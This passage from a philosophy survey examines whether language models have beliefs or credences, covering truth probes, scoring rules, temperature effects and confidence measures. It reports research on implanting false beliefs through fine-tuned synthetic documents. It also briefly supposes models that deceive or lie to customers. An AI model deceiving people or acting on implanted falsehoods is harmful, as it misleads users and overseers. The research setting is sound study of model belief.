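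Jackson's argument about a mother who can only just follow her daughter's report also applies fairly literally to language models. Every model has a maximum input length, so some claims just fit but would be too long with "probably" in front. If the model can be confident of such a claim, its confidence can't depend on reading the longer sentence. But a belief-first philosopher can answer that the activations might represent the probability even though "probably" isn't in the input.

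### A state that settles the question

Dualism is true of a model only if the model has both a graded state and a distinct state that makes it treat a claim as settled in later reasoning. Suppose the probe reads 0.9 for both "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The ferry is running", and a mistake about either would be equally bad. The model plans the morning around the museum without mentioning that it might be closed, but prepares a backup in case the ferry is cancelled. Any difference in the model's activations that explains this is a candidate for belief.

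The researcher could then try to produce the same state for the ferry while keeping the reading at 0.9. If the state is belief, the backup plan should disappear. On Ross and Schroeder's account, the state should also lose this effect when a mistake would be disastrous. If the traveller mentions that missing the ferry would mean missing an operation, the model should again take into account the 0.1 chance of a cancellation.

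Experiments like this might distinguish the credence-first view from weak dualism, although both predict that belief and high credence go together. A researcher can change a model's activations directly, and so might be able to change one state without changing the other, even if the two normally go together.

The state might also be partly outside the activations, in the text a model writes while it reasons. Once the model has written "So the museum is open", that sentence becomes part of the input for every later token. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that when models reasoned about the same case several times, probability estimates based on the same written reasoning were more alike than estimates based on different written reasoning. But a sentence could have this effect just by changing the model's confidence. A dualist would have to show that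 the sentence affects later reasoning in a way the new level of confidence doesn't explain.

A probe that sorts claims into categories isn't enough either. Dies and colleagues use a probe that gives each claim three readings, for true, false and neither, which add up to 1. They treat the model as believing the claim if "true" has the highest reading, disbelieving it if "false" does, and suspending belief if "neither" does. Readings of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 would therefore count as belief. But this all-or-nothing result comes from comparing graded readings, so it gives no reason to think that the model has a second kind of state besides the graded one.

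"Neither" also may not correspond to withholding judgment. The sentences in this category were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, so the probe may only be detecting that a name is unfamiliar. Someone can withhold judgment about whether a fair coin will land heads while knowing what a coin is.

If a single graded state explained everything a model does, that would be evidence against dualism. Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses, including probability estimates, decisions and bets, to each of several hundred cases. For the most capable models, a single number per case predicted the responses well, and adding a second number made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against a separate state of belief. But the responses were mostly judgments and decisions about one uncertain claim, and dualists expect belief to matter most when a model relies on that claim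 to answer a different question. A better test would resemble Johnson and colleagues' snail experiments, in which people used one judgment to make a further prediction.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a representation inside a language model has to be like for it to be useful to call it a belief, without choosing between the three views. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human credences don't carry over well. A model can't receive the winnings from a bet, and it's unclear that it would care about money if it could. But we can inspect and change every number it computes, which we can't do with a person.

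They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should be mostly right about questions to which we expect the model to know the answers.
- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
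- Use: the model should rely on it, in a way appropriate to belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy is the easiest to test but isn't enough. Researchers can only test it on questions they can answer themselves, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of some probes fell from over 80% on simple factual sentences to between 40% and 60% once the sentences included negations, which suggests the probes weren't simply detecting truth.

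Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Larger models do better on some tests of this kind, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) takes this as support for attributing beliefs to them. But properties other than truth are coherent too, since the claims that would be true in some other possible world are just as consistent with each other as the claims that are true in ours.

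Uniformity is a more practical requirement. If a model tracked truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Many philosophers could accept this, since dispositionalists and interpretationists don't require an internal representation. So failing this criterion is weaker evidence against belief than failing the others, especially since a better probe might find a common pattern.

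Testing whether a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. In one illustration, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true recommends the umbrella. If a researcher shifts this representation towards false and the model recommends the newspaper instead, this suggests the model was using it. Other cases are harder to interpret because what a model does also depends on what it is trying to do. For example, a model that is trying to deceive someone needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does.

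The three views also disagree about what "in a way appropriate to belief" means. A credence should lead the model to weigh the possibility that a claim is false, but on the dualist's account a belief should lead it to ignore that possibility. A representation might therefore meet the test of use for a credence but not for a belief.

### How accuracy and coherence depend on the attitude

The standards of accuracy and coherence also depend on whether a researcher is looking for beliefs or credences. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model's beliefs should mostly be true on the chosen questions, and should be logically consistent or nearly so. They say its credences should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule and obey the probability axioms.

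The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. For a credence of c in a single claim, the penalty is

> (1 − c)² if the claim is true, and c² if it is false

A lower score is better. The rule is strictly proper because a person expects the lowest penalty only if she reports her actual credence. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.8. If she reports 0.8, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Reporting 1 would raise it to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. Counting true beliefs can't reward her for the right degree of confidence, because a true belief earns the same credit however confident she was.

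Suppose a model has read about a fair lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. A probe gives 0.99 for each of the 100 sentences saying that a particular ticket will lose, 0 for their conjunction, and 1 for "One ticket will win."

These numbers are coherent as credences. Each ticket has a 0.01 chance of winning, and these chances add up to 1, which fits the fact that the tickets can't all lose. The readings also get as good a Brier score as anyone could without knowing the winner. Whichever ticket wins, the total penalty for the 100 ticket sentences is 99 × 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.99. The total would be 1 if every reading were 1, and 25 if every reading were 0.5.

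A researcher looking for beliefs might count the model as believing every sentence with a reading of at least 0.95. The model then has 101 beliefs, of which 100 are true, so it easily passes the test of accuracy. But its beliefs that each ticket will lose together contradict its belief that one of them will win, as in the lottery paradox, even though the same readings are coherent as credences.

The researcher could remove the contradiction by adjusting the probe so that no ticket sentence gets a reading of 0.95 or higher. If each reading were 0.94, the total penalty would rise to 99 × 0.06² + 0.94² = 1.24. The readings would also become incoherent, because the tickets' chances of winning would add up to 6 instead of 1. Forcing the probe to produce consistent beliefs would make it a worse measure of the model's credences.

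The three views disagree about what has gone wrong here. A credence-first philosopher who rejects closure can say that nothing has gone wrong, since reasonable people also have inconsistent beliefs about lotteries. She might add that the beliefs are nearly consistent, because removing any one of them would leave 100 that could all be true. A belief-first philosopher would say that the model believes each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, and that these beliefs are consistent with one another and with there being a winner. A dualist can say that the researcher has attributed beliefs to the model without evidence. To find out whether the model believes ticket 1 will lose, the researcher should check whether it later takes this for granted, for example by advising the owner to throw the ticket away.

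### Credence from "yes" and "no"

A different approach derives credences from output probabilities, without a probe. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, suggest asking a model whether a claim is true and comparing how likely it is to agree with how likely it is to disagree. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection, and define the model's credence in p as

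> cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

where as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing after the question "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total probability of all the ways of disagreeing.

Suppose a model is asked "Is it the case that the museum is open on Mondays?" and gives a probability of 0.45 to "yes", 0.09 to other ways of agreeing, and 0.06 to ways of disagreeing. The remaining 0.4 goes to answers that avoid the question. The probability of "yes" alone is too low as a credence, because the model can agree in other words. The total for agreement, 0.54, is also too low, because the model might avoid the question for reasons that have nothing to do with the museum. Leaving out the evasive answers gives a credence of 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9.

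This method turns token probabilities into a number for a whole claim, and it works for any claim that can be put as a question. But it discards information. A model that gives 0.009 to agreement, 0.001 to disagreement and 0.99 to "I can't tell" also gets a credence of 0.9, although it looks much more like someone who is withholding judgment. Someone who thinks withholding is a separate attitude would want to keep the "I can't tell" answers.

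Hofweber and colleagues also don't count answers such as "I am quite sure that p" as agreement. If they did, the model's statements about its confidence would help determine its credence, and nobody could use the credence to check whether those statements were accurate. They also say that a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France isn't a belief that the chance of this is 0.99. This rejects the simplest form of the belief-first view, but they assume it without argument.

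The definition shares a weakness with the betting account of credence, because a model that lies will say "yes" to claims it doesn't believe. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't apply to such models. A probe might avoid this problem, but only if it detects what the model represents as true rather than what it is about to say.

### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues don't think every language model should have coherent beliefs and credences, because they don't think every model has beliefs. They argue that we judge a belief by whether it is true. If a man believes he is the head chef at a French restaurant and he isn't, something is wrong with his belief, but nothing would be wrong if he only imagined it.

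They argue that the states of a pre-trained model have a different standard, because their function is to help predict text. A false picture of the world would meet this standard if it improved prediction more than a true one did. Such states are therefore not beliefs, even if they represent the world accurately. Fine-tuning can make truth part of the standard if raters reward truthful answers, because training then favours states that help the model to be truthful. Training on text that people have selected for its truth might have the same effect, as might connecting the model to the world through a camera.

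Herrmann and Levinstein are more open to the idea that pre-training alone could produce beliefs. They think it is a mistake to draw conclusions about how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection favored ancestors who reproduced, and we still keep track of the truth about many things. The comparison is awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, because if selection determines the standard, the standard for human belief might be reproductive success. They could reply that our ancestors' beliefs helped them because they were true. But accurate representations might help a model predict text for the same reason, and it isn't clear why that wouldn't be enough for belief. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge a question about fine-tuning, since raters can reward only what they think is true.

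If a model does aim at truth, it is easier to explain why its credences should be coherent than why its beliefs should be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues rely on a result James Joyce proved in 1998. For any credences that break the probability axioms, there are others that obey the axioms and have a lower Brier score whatever turns out to be true. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, its score would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in both cases, which is better because lower scores are more accurate.

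For beliefs, the argument is that an inconsistent set must contain something false, which conflicts with the aim of believing truths. But as with the lottery tickets, someone who aims at truth might reasonably accept one false belief to keep 99 true ones. The argument therefore supports coherent credences more strongly than consistent beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues don't require current language models to update by conditioning because, they say, it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model that cannot perceive anything. This seems too cautious, since a model can use information in its input to answer a question. *From Evidence to Belief* treats such information as evidence, and Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that a model may change its beliefs temporarily in response to it.

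Even when a norm applies, it can be hard to tell whether a model is violating it. Text from the internet is full of contradictions, so a model that learned it well might end up with contradictory states. If the model was then fine-tuned for truthfulness, an inconsistency could mean either that it failed to be rational or that it learned the text well. To distinguish these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues propose training new models on partly artificial text in which researchers control the number of contradictions.

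## How confidence and belief are measured in language models

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three common methods for measuring a language model's confidence, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* as an example. The simplest method is to ask the model. If it answers "75%" to "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the researcher records a credence of 0.75.

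She could instead ask "Who directed Fight Club?" many times and count the answers, which vary because the model picks each token partly at random. If it names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, she puts its credence that Fincher directed the film at about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, she puts that credence at about 0.4. Or she could write "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and use the output probability of the token "True", say 0.75, as the credence.

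The three methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose asking gives 0.75, counting gives 0.95 and the output probability is 0.8. If the researcher treats any credence of at least 0.9 as belief, she will conclude that the model believes Fincher directed the film only if she relies on the count.

Probing uses the model's activations rather than its answers. The researcher trains a probe on other sentences and then applies it to the activations for "Fincher directed Fight Club". She usually reads these activations at the last token, where attention can combine information from the whole sentence.

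### Whether models have credences to measure

Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though nobody has shown that they do, and that even if they do, the usual measures may not track those credences.

Scientists describe models as confident about film directors, not just about which token is likely to come next. Many of these scientists also say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could produce calibrated numbers, where claims with a score of 80% are true 80% of the time, by imitating a calibrated person. Calibration would be enough if they only wanted a useful number to attach to each answer, so their worry makes sense only if the model might have some confidence of its own that the numbers could fail to match. This argument is convincing about what scientists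 mean, but they could all be wrong about models.

Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. They set aside models' reports of their own confidence as evidence of credences, because models learn to imitate people, who often talk about how sure they are. They find it more promising to ask what best explains a model's abilities. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment using commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Credences about where things are might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language.

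Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, which gives some support to the idea that models have attitudes towards claims. But these attitudes might not be beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims, a probe could succeed by detecting those desires. And even a belief-like representation of truth might not come in degrees, as credence does, since the model might only tag each claim as true or false. A probe would still give readings such as 0.7, because its formula turns any activations into a number between 0 and 1. So a probe that separates truths from falsehoods is at least as good evidence for outright belief as for credence.

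To show that the state is graded, a researcher would have to connect its intermediate levels with intermediate behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues took a step in this direction when they made a model decline more or less often by changing its activations. Their experiment is better evidence for credence than accurate probes alone.

### How temperature affects the result

Before a model produces output probabilities, it gives each possible token an internal score. The program then converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. If there are only two possible answers, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of

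> e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(0/T))

where T is the temperature. This is 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. With a threshold of 0.9, the researcher would conclude that the model believes the first answer at a temperature of 0.5, but not at 1 or 2. Yet nothing in the model has changed. If it has credences, they should depend on what it learned in training and what it has read since, and not on a setting that the user can alter at will.

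The sampling method can have a similar effect. Under top-p sampling, the program chooses only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds some limit p. If the limit is 0.85 and the first answer has a probability of 0.88, the program will pick that answer every time. The researcher would count 100 identical answers and might put the model's credence at 1.

One reply is that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the right one to use. Training corrected the model's predictions at that temperature, so other values distort what it learned. Keeling and Street think this reply may solve the problem of temperature, and they suggest sampling with p set to 1, which removes the limit. On this view, the right figure in the example is 0.88.

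But 0.88 is then the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to come next. Showing that this is also its credence takes a further argument, which Keeling and Street say we lack. The reply is also weaker for fine-tuned models, because rewarding the answers that raters prefer changes the scores too. And researchers don't always use the training temperature. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8. That would raise the first answer's probability to 0.92, which is just enough for belief.

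The problem is worse for thresholds than for comparisons, since changing the temperature can move an answer's probability across a threshold but never changes which of two answers is more probable. Dualists may be less troubled by it, because they deny that a high probability of this kind would amount to belief.

### From tokens to propositions

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas credences are about propositions. Hofweber and colleagues' formula converts token probabilities into a credence by dividing the total probability of agreeing with a claim by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing with it.

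Keeling and Street object that a formula of this kind leaves out answers such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude towards the claim. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.12 to "Yes", 0.18 to "No" and 0.7 to "Probably". The formula gives a credence of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.18) = 0.4, although the model's most likely answer is that Fincher probably directed the film. If the researcher counted "Probably" as three-quarters of a "Yes", she would get 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.645, but she would have no obvious reason to choose three-quarters over two-thirds.

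The measured credence also depends on the wording of the question. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the questions mean the same thing. Hofweber and colleagues always ask "Is it the case that…?" to avoid this ambiguity, but another wording could give another credence. Averaging over many wordings might help, and we would probably do the same with a person whose answers varied.

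### Probes and the word "not"

Early truth probes had a similar problem with wording. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on a set of sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein reported in 2024 that adding sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" reduced accuracy from over 80% to roughly chance, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The method of Collin Burns and colleagues, which looks for coherent readings instead of using labelled sentences, also failed on negations.

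Later probes did better on some models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on affirmative sentences about six topics, such as cities and types of animal, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

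Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failure lay in the models and not the probes, since weaker models may not represent truth consistently. As a check, they replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. The probes had separated true from false sentences about animals perfectly in the trained model but did little better than chance in the randomized one, so they weren't creating the pattern themselves.

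But Bao and colleagues counted any result better than chance as a success, so success on all six topics doesn't mean that the probes were reliable. They also had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions, and 55% of its answers were correct. The probe classified 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct. So it classified about 93% of the correct answers as true, but also about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe is therefore useful for filtering answers, but it is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. If the model believed some of its wrong answers, a perfect probe for belief would classify those as true too.

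These results support the idea that capable models represent truth consistently, which both outright belief and credence would require. They don't show that the models have either attitude, because the experiments didn't test whether the models use the representation. Bao and colleagues also suspect that their probes detect a mixture of what is true and what people widely accept.

### Responding to evidence

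If models have credences, we can ask whether the credences change as they should. The experiments in *From Evidence to Belief*, presented at the NAACL conference on computational linguistics in 2025, test some simple Bayesian rules. Evidence for a claim should raise one's credence in it, evidence against it should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it alone. Two OpenAI models answered science questions and stated their confidence, sometimes after reading a passage. The average results were:

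| Passage | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo: correct | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Contains both kinds of sentence | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Comes from a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

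Both models followed the rule about supporting evidence but not the one about irrelevant evidence. Across the datasets, conflicting passages lowered stated confidence by a statistically significant amount only for GPT-4o. When a passage contained both supporting and conflicting sentences, the models responded almost as if the conflicting ones weren't there.

The rules, however, concern credence in a single claim, while the experiment measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. In one illustration, the model is given a passage about a flat tyre and asked which organelles animal cells use to convert food into energy. It answers "tire" with a confidence of 0.1, which doesn't show how confident it is that the answer is mitochondria. In another, the model reads that animals use chloroplasts and gives that answer with a confidence of 0.8, which may be a reasonable response to a misleading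 passage. A better test would measure confidence in the same answer before and after the model reads the evidence. The experiment therefore bears on credence less directly than it seems to, and it doesn't address outright belief.

The findings also depended on how confidence was measured. When a passage cited a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment instead of an eyewitness, the models tended to state higher confidence and repeat their answers more consistently, but their output probabilities didn't reliably rise. A researcher who measured only output probabilities might conclude that the reliability of evidence doesn't affect the models' confidence.

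*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) introduces a score for how well changes in a model's credences fit the theorem. For example, suppose a model gives two rival claims a credence of 0.5 each, then reads evidence that is four times as likely if the first is true. Its credence in the first should rise to 0.8. Larger and more capable pre-trained models fit the theorem more closely.

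Other work tests whether a model's credences are coherent at a single time. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) applied several established measures to claims whose truth is unsettled and found that current models lacked coherent probabilities. The incoherence may lie partly in what models report. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used a second network to extract probabilities from models' internal representations, and these were more coherent than the probabilities the same models stated. Some of that coherence comes from the method, which was designed to make the extracted probabilities obey rules such as additivity. The extracted probabilities were also close to the true ones, which is more impressive.

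Dies and colleagues found that their probe's readings were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest changes to become so. People's credences would probably be no more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing a model's probabilities for coherence within one role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model playing two different characters should give both characters the same opinions.

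### Implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closer to testing outright belief. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods: writing a persuasive prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with a fact, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 generated documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

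They then checked whether the model relied on the claim in other tasks. If the claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they might ask the model to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Someone who believed the claim would use it in both tasks without asking whether it was true, which is the role Ross and Schroeder give to belief. Models given a persuasive prompt or fine-tuned on documents mostly did this, except with the most absurd claims, but editing the network didn't work well.

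The difference between prompting and fine-tuning appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. In a separate test, letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer made almost no difference.

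Lennertz's distinction between believing and accepting fits these results quite well. Like Zelda, who relied on a $50 tip that she knew was slightly wrong, a prompted model uses the claim for the task but drops it under questioning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat everything in a marked part of the prompt as true, with the aim of producing deeper belief. This works better than prompting alone, but in a long argument the model still abandons these beliefs more easily than those it gets from fine-tuning on documents.

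Ordinary truth probes didn't detect the difference. In both prompted and fine-tuned models, they tended to classify the false claim as true and the original fact as false. So a probe can give the same result for a claim that a model will keep asserting when challenged and one that it will soon stop asserting.

Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true claims, some of them also implanted. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by fine-tuning. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up traces of the generated documents' wording, which included more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

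The experiment measures how widely a model relies on a claim and how hard that reliance is to dislodge, but not the model's credence in the claim. A credence-first philosopher could therefore say that the documents simply raised the model's confidence until it passed the threshold for belief. To test this, researchers would need to compare a prompted model and a fine-tuned model with equal confidence in the claim to see whether they still behaved differently.

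The scoring also hides how often a model withholds judgment. Slocum and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and they left out ambiguous responses. A model that endorsed the false claim half the time and was noncommittal the other half would therefore score 100%.

One of their cases is hard to reconcile with the view that a model simply believes a claim or doesn't. After fine-tuning, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Clarke could say that the second task made the model take seriously a possibility it had ignored in the first. Dorst could treat the model as having two sets of opinions, like the man who thinks on different occasions that Main Street runs in different directions.

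### Whether the measures agree

If stated confidence, repeated answers and probes all measured one underlying credence, they should roughly agree. Ghosh and colleagues compared them in five small models from the Qwen2.5 family, using 500 questions from each of six sets of trivia and mathematics problems. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the other two measures, with a correlation of 0.086, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Repeated answers and probes agreed moderately in most cases, but some agreement was to be expected because the researchers had trained the probe to predict whether a model's answers would vary. On most sets of trivia questions, a simple program that used only the words in the question predicted this variation about as well as the earliest probe that beat chance.

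Ghosh and colleagues found that models expressed confidence inconsistently across three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. The highest correlation between any two formats was 0.247. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing earned nothing. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in about 87% of cases, but passed on more than a quarter of those questions. By the threshold formula, answering is worthwhile at any credence above 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. A model with a credence of 0.9 that passes gives up an expected 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. So when a model gave 90 or higher and then passed, either the number wasn't its credence or it wasn't trying to maximize its expected score.

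Calibration can make stated confidence look better than it is. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three measures, about 28% of the answers were right. A model that always gave its confidence as 28% would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones. After adjustment, stated confidence was a little like this. It had the smallest calibration error, but agreement among repeated answers was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement also had the best Brier score (0.147, compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for stated confidence). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence or output probability is better, and shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers make the comparison.

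Several other studies find that models' internal states contain more information about whether an answer is right than their stated confidence does. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small fine-tuned models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes can partly separate right answers from wrong ones on the same questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three subject areas tested.

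A probe can predict whether a model's answer is right without measuring the model's credence. An overconfident person's credences predict his errors poorly. If a psychologist found a brain signal that predicted them better, that wouldn't show that the signal was his real credence. Likewise, a probe that predicts a model's errors better than the model's stated confidence does may be detecting information that the model doesn't use.

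More capable models are much more consistent. Smolin and Wilder could predict capable models' responses from a single estimate of confidence per case. The cases concerned the risk that a patient had kidney disease, the identity of the werewolf in a party game and the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder also described equivalent choices in different ways. For example, they might tell a model to act if the probability was above a third, tell it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet at 2:1 odds. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a type of description that they hadn't used to fit their statistical model. The models' stated probabilities were relatively good measures of this underlying confidence.

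This is fairly good evidence that those models have something like credence, at least if having a credence means behaving in a predictable pattern, as some philosophers think. It doesn't conflict with Ghosh and colleagues' results, because their largest model was small by current standards and they asked about confidence in the model's own answers.

Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. In work by Kumaran described in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer than of whether the answer was correct. Output probabilities, after calibration, tracked correctness. The same paper cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction in a model's activations associated with accuracy is nearly at right angles to the one associated with stated confidence, so activations can change along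 one with little change along the other. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether stated confidence is just a readout of output probabilities or a separate assessment of the answer. The findings by Kumaran and by Miao and Ungar favour a separate assessment.

A dualist might say that the state behind a model's stated confidence is closer to belief, because it goes with committing to an answer, and that the state that tracks accuracy is closer to credence. But the state behind stated confidence also comes in degrees, so a credence-first philosopher could call it the model's credence and say the model is badly calibrated. If a model that commits to an answer also stopped allowing for error in its later reasoning, that would support the dualist's view.

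## Whether the human question must be settled before the machine question

Philosophers still disagree about how belief and credence are related in people, while researchers are already looking for both in language models. One might object that the researchers have started too early. The argument would be:

1. To search a model for a representation of belief, a researcher needs a description of what she is looking for.
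2. The credence-first view, the belief-first view and dualism describe belief differently.
3. If she ignores these differences, she may report a belief where there is only graded information, or miss a belief that is there.
4. She can know which description to use only by finding out which view is true of humans.

Therefore, she has to settle the human question first.

Both mistakes described in the third premise are easy to imagine. Suppose a probe reads 0.95 for "The museum is open on Mondays", and the researcher counts anything above 0.9 as belief. If the model always prepares a backup plan in case the museum is closed, a dualist will say that it is confident the museum is open but doesn't believe it. If another model has a reading of 0.85 but plans its day around the museum without a backup, the researcher will report no belief, while the dualist will say that the model has one.

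Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that researchers bring different, often unstated, assumptions about the mind to the study of language models, and that these assumptions determine which evidence each researcher counts as relevant. Millière and Buckner think this explains why well-informed people reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Their observation supports the first three premises. The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because researchers can remedy an unstated assumption by stating it, which is much easier than proving it.

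### Answers that depend on the view

A researcher can report her results conditionally, as Herrmann and Levinstein do with their standards of accuracy and coherence. She can say that the first model believes the museum is open if belief is a credence above 0.9, but that she has found no separate state of the kind dualists describe. For the belief-first view, she would also report whether the model represents the museum as *probably* open.

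Often she won't need the conditions. Most defenders of the three views will agree that the model believes the museum is open if the reading is 0.99 and the model represents the claim as almost certain and relies on it in everything it does. The human question matters only in cases where they disagree.

Some of those cases call for a single answer, though. Suppose a regulator forbids companies to use models that lie to customers, and defines lying as asserting something one believes to be false. A model tells a buyer that a used car is safe when its credence in that is 0.4, so its credence that the car is unsafe should be 0.6. If belief only requires thinking something likely, the model believes the car is unsafe and has lied. If belief requires a credence of 0.9, the model has no belief either way and has only been reckless. The regulator can't act on both conclusions, but she could avoid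 the problem by rewriting the rule to forbid models from asserting anything in which their credence is below some level.

### Choosing a concept for its usefulness

Rewriting the rule changes the question from what belief is to which concept of belief would be useful. Herrmann and Levinstein openly do something similar. They admit that it might be more philosophically appealing to require a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence than to require them to be true, since a model trained on falsehoods might draw sensible conclusions that were wrong. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs better explain a model's success.

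This approach makes the research possible, but it changes the question. If no representation met their criteria, Herrmann and Levinstein would conclude that attributing beliefs to the model isn't very helpful. Someone asking whether the model has beliefs in the sense people do could reply that a state can exist without being helpful to researchers.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) expects researchers to refine, and perhaps replace, concepts such as belief and desire as they study machines. He proposes a broader class of "generalized propositional attitudes", which a system can have without having a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. With this broader notion, researchers can study what a model represents and aims at without first deciding whether it has mental states.

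Chalmers wants to build "thought logging" systems, which would list an AI system's attitudes as they change. The builders of these systems still have to decide what to record. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, and the next line of its log reads "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win" (Qf8 means moving the queen to f8). The three views of how belief relates to credence suggest different readings of this line. It could describe one graded state, a judgment accompanied by a separate credence, or a judgment that the move has a 0.8 chance of winning. On the second reading, the log should have two entries, because the judgment and the credence could change independently.

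David Lewis suggested a format for such entries in 1974. Each entry gives the degree to which a person believes or desires something, so the format has no place for outright belief that isn't a matter of degree. Lewis hoped to analyse all other attitudes in terms of these two, and would have added more if that failed. A cautious designer can likewise include separate entries for confidence, for what the system takes for granted and for its judgments about probability, even if some turn out to be redundant.

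### What an answer about humans would tell us

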